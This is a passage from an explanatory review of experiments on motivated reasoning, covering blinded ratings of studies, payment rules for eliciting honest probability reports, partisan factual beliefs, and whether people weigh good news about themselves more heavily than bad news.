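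Political groups also differ in their beliefs, however, so classifying people by identity does not remove the influence of those beliefs. Viewers may have expected one kind of protester to be more aggressive, and such expectations can affect how people interpret an ambiguous film. In another of Kahan's experiments, participants were more willing to call a well-qualified scientist an expert on global warming when the scientist took their group's position. Anyone confident in that position has some reason to doubt a scientist who rejects it.

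Kahan would call this last response confirmation bias, and uses unfamiliar topics to distinguish it from a political motive. In a 2009 experiment on the risks of nanotechnology, most people had no existing position to confirm, yet those who received information about it divided more along cultural lines than those who received none. This is good evidence against confirmation bias about nanotechnology itself, but weaker evidence against prior beliefs in general, because people who think that companies usually hide the dangers of new products can apply that belief to a product they have never heard of. Kahan thinks people reacted according to their groups' attitudes to technological risk, but those attitudes probably include beliefs as well as wishes.

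An experiment on geoengineering, meaning technology to counteract global warming, handles this problem better. Supporters of free markets tend to doubt climate change, perhaps because they dislike the regulation it seems to call for. They rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. Learning about a possible remedy gives people little information about whether the planet is warming, so their priors on that question should have stayed roughly the same while the political consequences of accepting the evidence changed. Readers could still have inferred something about the source's politics from the remedy discussed, but this objection is narrower than the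 one to outcome switching.

*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) also describes an experiment about a short test of reflective thinking. Participants took the test and then heard either that believers in climate change score higher on it or that sceptics do. They considered it a better measure of open-mindedness when they heard that their own side scored higher, and this difference was largest among participants with the highest scores. Kahan concludes that skilled reasoners use their skill to protect their identity. But people who sincerely consider their opponents closed-minded should also doubt a test on which those opponents do well, and skilled reasoners may apply that belief more consistently.

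### Rating the methods before knowing the result

Readers who do not yet know what a study found cannot rate it lower because of its result. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) used this idea in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated a study's quality before learning its result (blinded ratings), and the others rated it afterwards. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) gives the details.

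In the first experiment, 501 people reported how much they supported the death penalty and, separately, how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They then read about a study comparing murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where one state in each pair had the death penalty. They answered eight questions about the study's quality, including whether ten pairs were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime. Half the participants answered before learning the result, and the other half answered after reading that murder rates were lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

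The second experiment, with 500 people, used a study which found that trigger warnings (notices about distressing content) did not reduce anxiety. The third repeated the death-penalty version with 1,007 people. The table shows their average quality ratings on a 1-to-7 scale. "Weak" and "strong" mean beliefs one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Prior belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before the result | Rated after the result |
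|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Strong | 5.19 | 5.32 |

Before they knew the result, sceptics and believers rated the methods almost the same. Afterwards their ratings differed by 1.2 points, nearly all because sceptics gave lower ratings. Ordinary outcome switching could not have shown this, because it compares ratings made after a welcome result with ratings made after an unwelcome one, and includes none made without a result.

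In the fourth experiment, 2,002 participants rated the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, with a false result that either liberals or conservatives were about twice as biased as the other side. Here the blinded ratings did differ by politics. Each point of warmth towards liberals, on a scale from −10 to 10, went with a quality rating 0.04 higher, perhaps because liberals had more trust in this kind of research. Among people who knew the result, the figure was 0.11 when conservatives came out as more biased and −0.06 when liberals did. These are shifts of 0.07 and −0.10 from the blinded baseline, so the conservative-friendly result had at least as much effect as the liberal-friendly one. Without the baseline, the liberal-friendly result would have appeared to have the larger effect.

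Blinding also affected how people responded to the result later. In the first experiment, opponents of the death penalty who had rated the methods blind later found the study 0.40 points more credible than opponents who had not. Their higher quality ratings would have predicted a difference of 0.61, so about a third of the benefit disappeared once they knew the result. In the third experiment, blinded sceptics also revised their beliefs about deterrence more than sceptics who were not blinded.

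Celniker and Ditto conclude that preferences and prior beliefs biased the ratings independently, but the results varied across experiments. When the analysis included both, only beliefs about deterrence had a clear effect in the first experiment, only support for trigger warnings did in the second, and both preferences and beliefs did in the third. Most of the effect in the third was shared between the two, and the analysis could not assign it to either. Support and belief, each measured with a single question, correlated at .72 in the first experiment and .76 in the third. In the earlier example of a false preference effect, noise in the belief scale would reduce a true correlation of .8 to about .72, the same as in the first experiment. Two noisy measures of one underlying opinion could also both appear to matter. The trigger-warning result is harder to explain as noise in the belief scale,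 since beliefs had almost no effect there, but it comes from one fairly small experiment (p = .018).

### What blinding settles

Comparing the blinded and unblinded ratings shows that knowing the result changed how people judged the methods, and that the change depended on their existing opinions. Different preferences for research methods cannot explain this, because they affect both groups equally. Whether the change is a bias depends on what a reader can reasonably infer about the methods from the result.

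Celniker argues that readers who want the truth should not let a study's result affect how they rate its methods. Celniker also considers Baron and Jost's objection that it can be rational to mark down a study that contradicts a confident belief, and replies that this defence works only if the reader knows the truth for certain, and that otherwise the reader could never correct a false belief. But Anna was only 80% sure of her view, and she rightly lowered her opinion of the consultant while still moving towards his answer.

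The lopsided pattern in the table does not rule out Bayesian readers either. The sceptics were close to the bottom of the belief scale (1.3 out of 7), while the believers were only somewhat above the midpoint (5.1). Suppose a sceptic gives deterrence a 5% chance and a believer gives it 60%, and both judge the study as Anna judged the consultant, starting from a 50% chance that it is sound. On learning that the study found deterrence, the sceptic should lower the chance that it is sound to 9%, and the believer should raise it to 55%. The sceptic reacts much more strongly even if neither reader wants a particular answer.

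This defence applies to questions about whether a study is sound overall. It works badly for a question such as whether ten pairs of states are enough, because the reader already knows the number of pairs and the result does not change it. Celniker included such questions for this reason, but then averaged all eight answers, including one about how valid the results would be. The average therefore combines ratings that a Bayesian could revise after seeing the result and ratings that should stay the same.

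Even on sample size, a surprising result could prompt an honest reader to look again and notice a real weakness. A comparison of ten pairs of states is thin evidence, and the sceptics' rating of 4.11 may be closer to a statistician's opinion than the blinded rating of 5.2. Blinded ratings are a benchmark for impartiality, not necessarily for accuracy. Readers who check only unwelcome studies will still get a distorted picture of the research, whether they check because they are surprised or because they want the result to be wrong.

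### A checklist for reading such a study

- Look at the exact question that participants answered. A rating of the sample size is better evidence of bias than a rating of overall quality, which is better than a change in belief.
- Ask what someone with no stake in the issue could learn from the switched result or endorsement.
- Check that the researchers measured beliefs and preferences separately, before the switch, and let the effect of the switch depend on each.
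- Find the correlation between the two measures and the number of questions behind each. If the correlation is high and each has a single question, an "independent" effect of preferences may be measurement error.
- Look for a group that rated the material without knowing the result or the source.
- If the topic is new to participants, consider which broader beliefs they could have applied to it.
- Be wary of an effect much larger than .245 from a small sample.

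## Paying for honest reports of belief

Every test so far relies on what people say they believe, and people sometimes say things they don't believe. A partisan may dispute good economic news to deny the other side credit, and a student may claim to have done well in a quiz because an experimenter is watching. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, describe an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people judged whether they had beaten another group's average quiz score. Those who announced their answer to the room as well as typing it rated themselves higher than those who only typed it. Having an audience gave them no new information about their scores, so some of them probably claimed more than they believed in order to impress.

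An experimenter who compares insincere answers with the Bayesian benchmark may mistake them for motivated reasoning. Payment can help by making insincere answers cost the respondent money. This requires incentive-compatible elicitation, a payment rule under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected result.

Some rewards for accuracy encourage people to exaggerate how sure they are. Suppose an experimenter asks for the probability of rain and pays $10 times the reported probability if it rains, and $10 times the reported probability of no rain if it doesn't. Someone who is 60% sure of rain can expect to earn $5.20 by saying 60%, but $6 by saying 100%.

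### Three payment rules

The quadratic score, which Brier introduced in 1950, makes large errors disproportionately expensive. With $10 at stake, a person who reports the probability r receives

$10 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens

$10 × [1 − r²] if it does not

If the person's true belief is p, the expected payment works out as

$10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

The person controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. Honesty therefore maximizes the average payment, but not everyone wants to do that. Someone who is 80% sure and says so will get $9.60 if right and $3.60 if wrong. Saying 74% changes these amounts to $9.32 and $4.52, which lowers the average payment by less than 4 cents and reduces the risk. If this person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, 74% is the best report.

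More generally, a risk-averse person's best report satisfies

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × (value of an extra dollar if the event happens) / (value of an extra dollar if it does not)

Risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, because they are paid more if the outcome they consider likelier occurs, and an extra dollar is worth less to them in that case. In an updating experiment, this would look like updating too little on the evidence.

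Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid the problem by varying the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error of their report, r, is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Because participants win either the prize or nothing, anyone who wants the highest chance of winning should report their true belief, p, whatever their attitude to risk. For events with known probabilities, participants' reports were closer to the truth under this rule than under the quadratic score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed these results with separate groups of participants for the two rules.

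The matching-probability method, which Grether and Karni each proposed in some form, works by comparing two bets. After the participant reports r, the computer draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is no higher than r, the participant wins the prize if the event happens. If x is higher, the participant plays a lottery that pays the prize with probability x. The total chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2

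The first term is the chance of getting the bet on the event and winning it. The second is the chance of getting the lottery, 1 − r, times the lottery's average chance of paying out, (1 + r)/2. The slope of this formula with respect to r is p − r, so the chance of winning peaks at r = p.

The method is easier to understand as a list of 100 choices. In each row the participant chooses between "$10 if it rains" and a lottery whose chance of paying $10 rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The report is the row where the participant switches to the lottery, and the computer picks one row to pay out. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, points out that reporting honestly is then optimal for anyone who prefers to get the better option in every row. Under the binarized rule, people also have to average their chances of winning over two outcomes. Mobius and colleagues chose the matching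 method to measure students' beliefs about their test performance because it allows for risk aversion.

### Misreporting is cheap

A person who believes 80% but reports 70% under the matching method gets the wrong option in about ten of the 100 rows. In those rows the lottery pays between 70% and 80% of the time, while the bet they gave up would have paid 80% of the time. They lose an average of 5 percentage points in a tenth of the rows, so the misreport lowers their overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, or 5 cents on a $10 prize. For a report r and a belief p, the loss in the chance of winning is (r − p)²/2, and it is twice as large under the binarized rule.

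| Rule | What the participant gets | Expected cost of a 10-point misreport with $10 at stake | When honesty is the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | An amount that falls with the squared error | 10 cents | The person is indifferent to risk |
| Binarized rule | A chance of $10 that falls with the squared error | 10 cents | The person maximizes the overall chance of winning |
| Matching method | A bet on the event, or a lottery with better odds than the report | 5 cents | The person prefers the better option in every row |

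Even the small pleasure of reporting a preferred belief can outweigh such sums. Suppose a student values reporting 100% rather than 0% at $1, and this value rises linearly with the report. With a $10 prize, the student would overstate the true belief by 10 points under the matching method and by 5 under the binarized rule. With a $100 prize, the overstatement under the matching method would be 1 point. Payment therefore reduces insincerity by an amount that depends on the prize and cannot be inferred from the fact that a rule is incentive-compatible.

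### Does explaining the rule help?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule gets people to report a probability they already know. They told students that the computer would choose a red or a blue urn, gave them the probability of red (for example, eight in ten), and asked them to report that probability. All the students read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

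One group of students also saw their exact chances of winning for any report they considered, and 41.5% of their answers were wrong, compared with 21.7% in a group without these figures. When the true probability was not 50%, the informed students misreported it more than half the time, and more often towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. Risk aversion did not predict who did this.

The figures on the screen may explain the errors. For a true probability of 80%, lowering the report to 70% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This lowers the overall chance of winning because red is four times as likely as blue, but a student who overlooks that sees a gain bigger than the loss. Some students said afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. A calculator that combined the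 two chances brought the error rate down to 32.5%. With a short verbal description of how the computer decides the prize, without numbers, the error rate was 24.5%, close to the rate with no details.

Reports pulled towards 50% can hide real differences. Danz and colleagues repeated a study of confidence in an arithmetic tournament. When participants weren't told the details of the incentives, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well rated theirs. When participants were told the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically clear.

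Reports pulled toward 50% can also make unbiased updating look biased. Danz and colleagues estimate that informed students moved their reports 15% of the way to 50% for some probabilities and 29% for others. A perfect Bayesian who is 70% sure of being in the top half of a test, and gets a message that is correct 75% of the time, should move to 87.5% after good news and 43.75% after bad news. If every report moves a fifth of the way to 50%, the experimenter sees 66% become 80% or 45%. In log-odds, the reported change is 66% of the Bayesian amount after good news and 79% after bad news. The participant therefore appears to give bad news more weight, despite treating both equally.

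Danz and colleagues' result may not apply to every version of the task. Healy and Kagel had pairs of participants agree on a joint report by text chat, and read the chats for signs of deliberate misreporting. Among teams using the binarized rule, ten tried the on-screen calculator but still reported their stated belief, and only two reported something else. When participants worked alone with this rule, 97% correctly reported a 60% probability, but only 85% correctly reported a 50% one. Without details of the rule, the figures were 92% and 94%. Healy suggests that the slider in the Pittsburgh experiment may have made answers inexact. The true probability, which changed on every screen, may also have been displayed too small, making it easier for the payment figures to distract people. In Healy and Kagel's preliminary data, details of the rule didn't help on easy questions but may have helped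 people concentrate on hard ones.

Switching to the matching method does not clearly solve the problem. Sun's *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (2022) found that telling participants about the method's incentives also increased false reports, because participants misunderstood the incentives. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), participants found the matching method hardest to understand. Neither it nor the binarized rule produced more accurate reports of known probabilities than a flat fee did.

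These experiments are good tests of whether a rule confuses people. They are less useful for testing whether payment stops people from saying what they like to say, since hardly anyone prefers to say that an urn is red. To learn whether payment is worthwhile for a question about politics or intelligence, an experimenter should compare paid and unpaid answers to that question.

### When the participant has a stake

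The rules above assume that the prize is worth the same to the participant whether or not the event happens. Experiments on directional motives often break this assumption on purpose by giving people a reason to hope for one outcome. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, a 2010 draft of their article, Hossain and Okui warn that their rule then fails. They cite a proof by Karni and Safra that every other scoring rule also fails unless the experimenter knows exactly how the person values money in each outcome.

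Suppose a participant will receive $20 if a coin lands heads, and can win another $10 by reporting the probability of heads. Money is more useful to this person after tails, when the $20 is lost, so it makes sense to bet on tails as insurance. Under both the binarized rule and the matching method, the best report is

reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if the event happens) / (value of the prize if it does not)

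The last factor has the same position as the directional motive M in the earlier odds formula. A person who hopes for heads will hedge by reporting too low a probability, which can cancel out wishful thinking or make an unbiased person look pessimistic. The size of the effect depends on how people think about their money. If satisfaction grows with the square root of money, a participant who considers only the winnings from the experiment would report 24% for a fair coin, while one who adds them to $100 of other money would report 48%.

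Experimenters can prevent this by paying either the $20 stake or the belief question, never both, and letting chance decide which. When the belief question is paid, the participant has no stake to insure. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, similarly paid participants for one randomly chosen task out of three. But each task then pays only some of the time, which lowers the average value of the stake and makes the 5-cent penalty even smaller on average. Healy lists two experiments that looked for hedging between tasks and found little or none. Random payment is still an easy precaution, but it can't remove a stake outside the experiment, such as the result of a medical test.

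### Betting on oneself

When people report beliefs about their own ability, the matching method offers them a choice between a bet on themselves and a lottery. Benoît and colleagues suspected that people enjoy betting on themselves. They would then inflate their reports even if they judged their ability accurately, because a higher report makes them more likely to get that bet.

The experiment involved 610 participants in Amsterdam and Munich. They first did a memory task with strings of numbers, then estimated their chance of placing in the top half on a logic quiz. For one group, the alternative to a bet on the quiz was an ordinary lottery. For the other, it was a bet on their own performance in the memory task, with the odds adjusted to make the two methods financially equivalent. Because the second group was betting on its own performance either way, a preference for doing so gave it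 no reason to inflate its estimates.

The average report was 64.2% in the first group and 54.5% in the second. Since half of all participants place in the top half, the average should be 50%. The standard method therefore showed 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence, of which at least 9.7 came from something other than belief. The remaining 4.5 points could be real overconfidence or a wish to make a good impression that the second method does not remove.

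Benoît and colleagues estimate that people raise their reports by about 18% of their true belief to bet on themselves. If this is right, the inflation could also distort studies of updating. Someone who is really 50% sure of being in the top half, and moves correctly to 75% after good news or 25% after bad, would report 59% at first and then 88% or 29%. Starting from the reported 59%, Bayes' rule gives 81% and 32%. The reports overshoot Bayes' rule by 7 points after good news and by 3 after bad, so someone who updates correctly appears to favour good news. A neutral control task about someone else's score would not reveal the error, because participants in it are not betting on themselves. The calculation assumes that inflation grows with belief, for which Benoît and colleagues found only mixed evidence. However, adding a constant 10 points to every report would also make the response to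 good news look stronger.

The binarized rule has a related problem, because it pays people who report less than 50% mainly for having done badly. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people dislike betting that they did badly.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Payment has had its most striking effects in surveys about political facts. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether people believe these answers or give them to support their party. Paying for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by more than half. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" shrank it by about 80%.

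Paying for "don't know" matters because a person who has no idea would otherwise have to pick an answer, and may as well pick the one that flatters their party. If "don't know" pays a third as much as a correct answer, someone who wants the most money will give an answer only if they are more than a third sure of it. Many participants took the smaller payment, which suggests that they had been giving party-friendly answers they didn't much believe.

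*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found a similar effect in national surveys about the state of the economy. Payment and an on-screen request to answer accurately each reduced the difference between the answers of supporters and opponents of the president's party.

Later studies disagree about how common insincere answers are, and the rate evidently varies from one question to another. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. The 2009 crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other photograph. Since they could see the answer, most of them were probably expressing support for Trump. But Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, found little insincerity among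 people who endorsed political rumours, and Graham and Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, concluded that most Republicans who said the 2020 election was stolen meant it.

Researchers also disagree about what a smaller gap means. Bullock and colleagues interpret it to mean that people already held much the same beliefs and payment got them to say so. But payment also strengthens the accuracy motive. A participant who stands to earn a dollar may search their memory more fairly and arrive at a different belief. In that case, the unpaid answer was sincere and a product of motivated reasoning. Rewards for honesty and for accuracy go together even in theory. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, show that rules which all reward honest reporting differ in how strongly they reward the work of forming a better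 estimate.

The results so far fit both interpretations. The on-screen request in Prior and colleagues' surveys could have made people more sincere or more careful. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information* (2023), Rathje and colleagues paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. Partisan bias fell by about 30%, mostly because people accepted more true headlines that favoured the other party. They may have recognised these headlines as true all along, or payment may have led them to consider the headlines more fairly.

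A participant can also earn the money by giving an answer they don't believe. A voter who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can enter the official number because the experimenter will count it as correct. Strictly speaking, paid answers show what participants think will be marked correct. Researchers could detect this by asking participants separately what the official figure is and whether they trust it.

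Varying when the payment is announced can help show whether it makes people report more sincerely or reason more carefully. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, a request for accuracy changed people's judgements only if they heard it before seeing the evidence. An experimenter could give everyone the same article and tell half of them about the payment before they read it and the other half afterwards. Both groups would have the same incentive to report honestly, but only the first would know about it while reading. If the partisan gap is smaller in the first group, the payment affected how people processed the article. Similar gaps would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since people who hear about the money afterwards can still reconsider what they remember.

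Payment can weaken the motive a study is trying to detect, so unpaid people might have a directional bias even if paid participants show none. If a bias survives payment, insincere answers are a less likely explanation, though they remain possible when the penalties are only a few cents.

### Choosing a procedure

An experimenter has to decide which quantity to ask about before choosing a payment rule. A study of updating needs probabilities to calculate a Bayesian benchmark. A survey of partisan facts may need only the answer that people consider most likely, in which case the experimenter can pay for correct answers. Danz and colleagues favour these coarser questions when they suffice, because they are easy to explain and make the cost of a wrong choice clearer. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends asking for the probability that one randomly chosen person cooperated in a game,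 instead of the share of people who did, because a belief about a share is a distribution over possible shares. For a quantity such as a test score, Healy would pay for a guess within a fixed distance of the truth, or ask for the median. The design with uninformative messages requires the median.

The experimenter must also be able to check the answer, which no one can do for a question like whether the death penalty deters murder. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and finds limited and generally weak evidence that they work. It is usually better to ask about something checkable that bears on the claim, such as next year's murder rate in a particular state.

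For probabilities, the matching method in list form is a reasonable default because it makes the weakest assumptions about how people reason. There is now little reason to use the quadratic score. For questions about the participant's own ability, the experimenter should use Benoît and colleagues' version, in which both options are bets on the participant, though it is more complicated. If participants have a financial stake in the event, the experimenter should pay for either the stake or the belief, but not both.

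Healy disagrees with Danz and colleagues about the evidence, but their advice on how much to explain is compatible. The instructions can truthfully say that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning, and describe in words how the computer awards the prize. The screen where people enter their beliefs should not show the chances of winning for each report. Healy would make the full list of chances available in the instructions or an optional window, and have people type their belief as a number.

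Asking participants to report a few known probabilities, such as 20% and 70%, will show whether they pull their reports towards 50%. This check belongs in a pilot, because Danz and colleagues could not recover the gender gap afterwards from the distorted reports that hid it. In the main study, paying a randomly chosen group a flat fee will show how much the incentive changes the answers. If the budget allows, a third group should have the chance to win a much larger prize. If a directional bias shrinks as the prize grows, participants may have been reporting insincerely for the smaller prize, or the money may have changed how they reasoned. Announcing the larger prize to some participants only after they have seen the evidence would help to distinguish these explanations.

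## Good and bad news of known accuracy

When an experimenter records each person's prior and then provides messages of known accuracy, Bayes' rule gives one correct posterior for each person. The experimenter can then check whether people's updates fall further short of that posterior after bad news than after good news.

Mobius and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2005. Students at a large private university had four minutes to answer up to 30 questions from an online IQ test. They then reported the chance that they had scored in the top half of everyone who took the same version. In each of the next four rounds, they received a message placing them in the top or bottom half and reported the chance again. The experimenters paid for these reports by the matching method, with a $3 prize.

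The students read that each message was equally likely to come from Wise Bob, a robot that always reports the truth, or Joke Bob, a robot that picks an answer at random. Each message therefore had a 75% chance of being correct. A "top half" message had a likelihood ratio of 3 and a "bottom half" message a ratio of 1/3, whatever the student thought of IQ tests.

Of the 1,058 students who finished, Mobius and colleagues kept 656 for their main analysis. They excluded anyone who ever moved in the wrong direction, for example by becoming more confident after bad news, and anyone who never changed their answer.

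### The log-odds regression

The regression starts from the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

For a message that is correct 75% of the time, the last term is ln 3 (about 1.1) after good news and −ln 3 after bad news. Real people may count each term for more or less than it is worth, so the regression gives each one a weight:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + β_G × G × ln 3 − β_B × B × ln 3 + error

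G is 1 after good news and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 after bad news and 0 otherwise. Each message is either good or bad news, so the equation needs no constant.

| Weights | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ, β_G and β_B all equal 1 | Bayesian updating |
| β_G and β_B both below 1 | Conservatism |
| β_G greater than β_B | Asymmetric updating that favours good news |
| β_B greater than β_G | Asymmetric updating that favours bad news |
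| δ below 1 | The person treats the prior as closer to 50% than they reported |

In the students' data, β_G was 0.370 and β_B was 0.302. A student who thinks her chance of being in the top half is 50% has log prior odds of zero, so δ makes no difference. Under Bayes' rule, she would move to 75% after good news or 25% after bad news. With the students' weights, her odds after good news are 3^0.370, or 1.50, which is a probability of 60%. Her odds after bad news are 0.72, a probability of 42%. She rises by 10 points or falls by 8, instead of moving 25 points either way.

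The weights also yield an estimate of M, the multiplier that represented a wish in the earlier odds formula. Suppose a person counts every message at a fraction c of its strength, and a wish then multiplies the odds by M whatever the message was. In that case

β_G = c + ln M / ln 3

β_B = c − ln M / ln 3

For these students, c is 0.336 and M is 1.04. After each message, good or bad, the odds they gave themselves of being in the top half were about 4% higher than conservatism alone would produce. This upward bias is small compared with the conservatism, but it would build up over many messages.

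### How firm is the lean towards good news?

The difference between the two weights is statistically significant (p < 0.001). By another measure, the students revised their beliefs only 35% as much as Bayesians with the same priors would, and 15% more after good news than after bad. These figures come from the 2011 working paper. In the version published in 2022, Mobius and colleagues again report that people substantially overweight good news and update too little overall.

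A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. By chance, 224 students received two good messages and two bad ones, which cancel out. Their confidence should have ended where it began, but it rose by 4.8 points on average. Conservatism alone can't explain the rise, because someone who underreacts equally to both kinds of message also returns to the starting point. A fading prior could explain some of it, since a student who began at 30% and gradually forgot why would drift up towards 50%. But when Mobius and colleagues corrected for error in the reported priors, they found no clear sign of fading.

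Some students may not have believed the stated accuracy. A student who thinks the messages are correct only 60% of the time will use a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which gives both good and bad news a weight of 0.37. Such distrust could explain nearly all the conservatism, but not the gap between the weights on good and bad news.

Differences in ability do not explain the gap, which appears in both the top and bottom halves of students. Ability could have produced such a gap because students who did well receive most of the good messages. Suppose everyone treats good and bad news alike, but students in the top half count each message at 0.5 of its strength and the others at 0.3. Three quarters of the good messages go to the top half and three quarters of the bad messages go to the bottom half, so the average weight would be 0.45 for good news and 0.35 for bad, a bigger gap than the real one.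 Mobius and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each half. The weights were 0.381 for good news and 0.317 for bad in the bottom half, and 0.364 and 0.276 in the top half.

An average weight can also hide very different kinds of behaviour. In each round, about 36% of all participating students repeated their previous answer. If 40% of people ignore a message and the rest apply Bayes' rule perfectly, the average weight is 0.6, although nobody gave the message a weight of 0.6.

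### A robot's score as the neutral control

Mobius and colleagues added a neutral control to see how much of the conservatism and asymmetry was ordinary error. A month after the main experiment, 78 of the students repeated the task with messages about a robot's performance instead of their own. Each student's robot had a stated chance of being in the top half, within a few percentage points of the chance the student had given themselves after the IQ test. The analysis compares students who saw the same sequence of messages both times.

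| Students included | Own score: good news | Own score: bad news | Robot's score: good news | Robot's score: bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who never moved in the wrong direction and revised at least once | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.788 | 0.686 |
| Everyone | 0.252 | 0.161 | 0.310 | 0.155 |

Among students who never updated their beliefs in the wrong direction, the weights on news about the robot were about twice as large as those on news about their own score. Concern for their own score seems to have made these students less responsive to both good and bad news. A wish that only added a bonus to the odds would have raised the weight on good news and lowered the weight on bad news.

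Mobius and colleagues explain this with a model of a person who enjoys thinking she is able but must make decisions that depend on her ability. If she only overweighted good news, her confidence would be higher on average but would swing widely, and some swings would lead to bad decisions. By also responding less to all news, she keeps her confidence pleasant and stable. In this model, a directional motive can cause conservatism, which is usually treated as a simple error. About 10% of the students were also willing to pay to avoid finding out which half they were in, and this was more common among the less confident. People who only wanted to be accurate would have no reason to pay to avoid that information.

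The control supports the motivated account of conservatism better than the motivated account of asymmetry. The gap between the good-news and bad-news weights was about 0.10 for the robot, the same as for the students' own scores. Mobius and colleagues note that the robot gap was smaller relative to the weights, but with everyone included it was larger for the robot in both absolute and relative terms. Few students had any reason to hope that a robot was clever, so the gap may have another cause, such as people finding the word "top" easier to act on than "bottom".

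The comparison is also small, with its stricter version using 160 updates from the two tasks combined, about as many as 20 students would supply. The robot task always came second, after the students had practiced, and it began from a stated probability instead of a personal impression. Random task order and a larger sample would have made the comparison more convincing. The 2022 version of the paper reports a series of experiments, and Mobius and colleagues still conclude that both biases are substantially weaker when people's egos are not involved.

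### Experiments that found something else

Studies disagree about whether people give more weight to good news, bad news or neither. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) reviews several of them. Eil and Rao found that people gave more weight to good news about their intelligence and beauty. Ertac found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance, but some of Ertac's messages revealed the answer completely, which makes the weights hard to compare. Barron used draws from urns instead of news about ability, assigned the priors, made £10 depend on the outcome, and found no extra weight on good news.

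Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, collected far more data on each person. They gave 297 students in Denmark three tests, of reasoning, language and arithmetic. After each test, the students received six messages, which were 70% accurate, about whether they were in the top half of a group of eight. Each student made 18 updates.

Coutts compared good and bad news with several kinds of neutral news. The 326 participants, recruited at New York University, estimated the chances of four events: two outcomes of dice rolls, a correct guess about the temperature on a past day, and a score in the top 15% on a quiz. For the quiz, 30% of participants judged a stranger's score instead of their own. Participants received three messages about each event, each correct two thirds of the time. Before each event, they drew a token from a bag to find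 out whether they could win $80 if the event happened.

The table shows the weights from these experiments. "Yes" is a message that the event happened, which is good news when the event is one's own success.

| Study | Event | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobius and colleagues | Own score | 0.370 | 0.302 |
| Buser and colleagues, wrong moves included | Own score | 0.358 | 0.254 |
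| Buser and colleagues, wrong moves excluded | Own score | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| Coutts | Own score | 0.590 | 0.834 |
| Coutts | Stranger's score | 0.709 | 0.732 |
| Coutts | Temperature guess | 0.684 | 0.818 |
| Coutts | Easier dice event | 0.476 | 0.821 |
| Coutts | Harder dice event | 0.404 | 0.886 |

Coutts's participants gave more weight to bad news than to good news about their own quiz scores, but they also gave more weight to "no" than to "yes" when the event was a roll of the dice. Across all events where participants had a stake, either $80 or their pride, the weights were 0.594 for "yes" and 0.782 for "no". Where they had no stake, the weights were 0.576 and 0.812. The two gaps are statistically indistinguishable, so the asymmetry probably has little to do with wanting an outcome. Raising the payment for accurate reports from $3 to $20 made no difference, which is some evidence that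 participants reported their beliefs sincerely.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

#### Moves in the wrong direction

The result of the Danish experiment depends on how the analysis treats updates in the wrong direction. These made up about 10% of all updates and were roughly twice as common after bad news as after good news. With them included, students clearly gave more weight to good news. Buser and colleagues then dropped every test on which a student had made such an update, which removed about half the data, and the difference disappeared.

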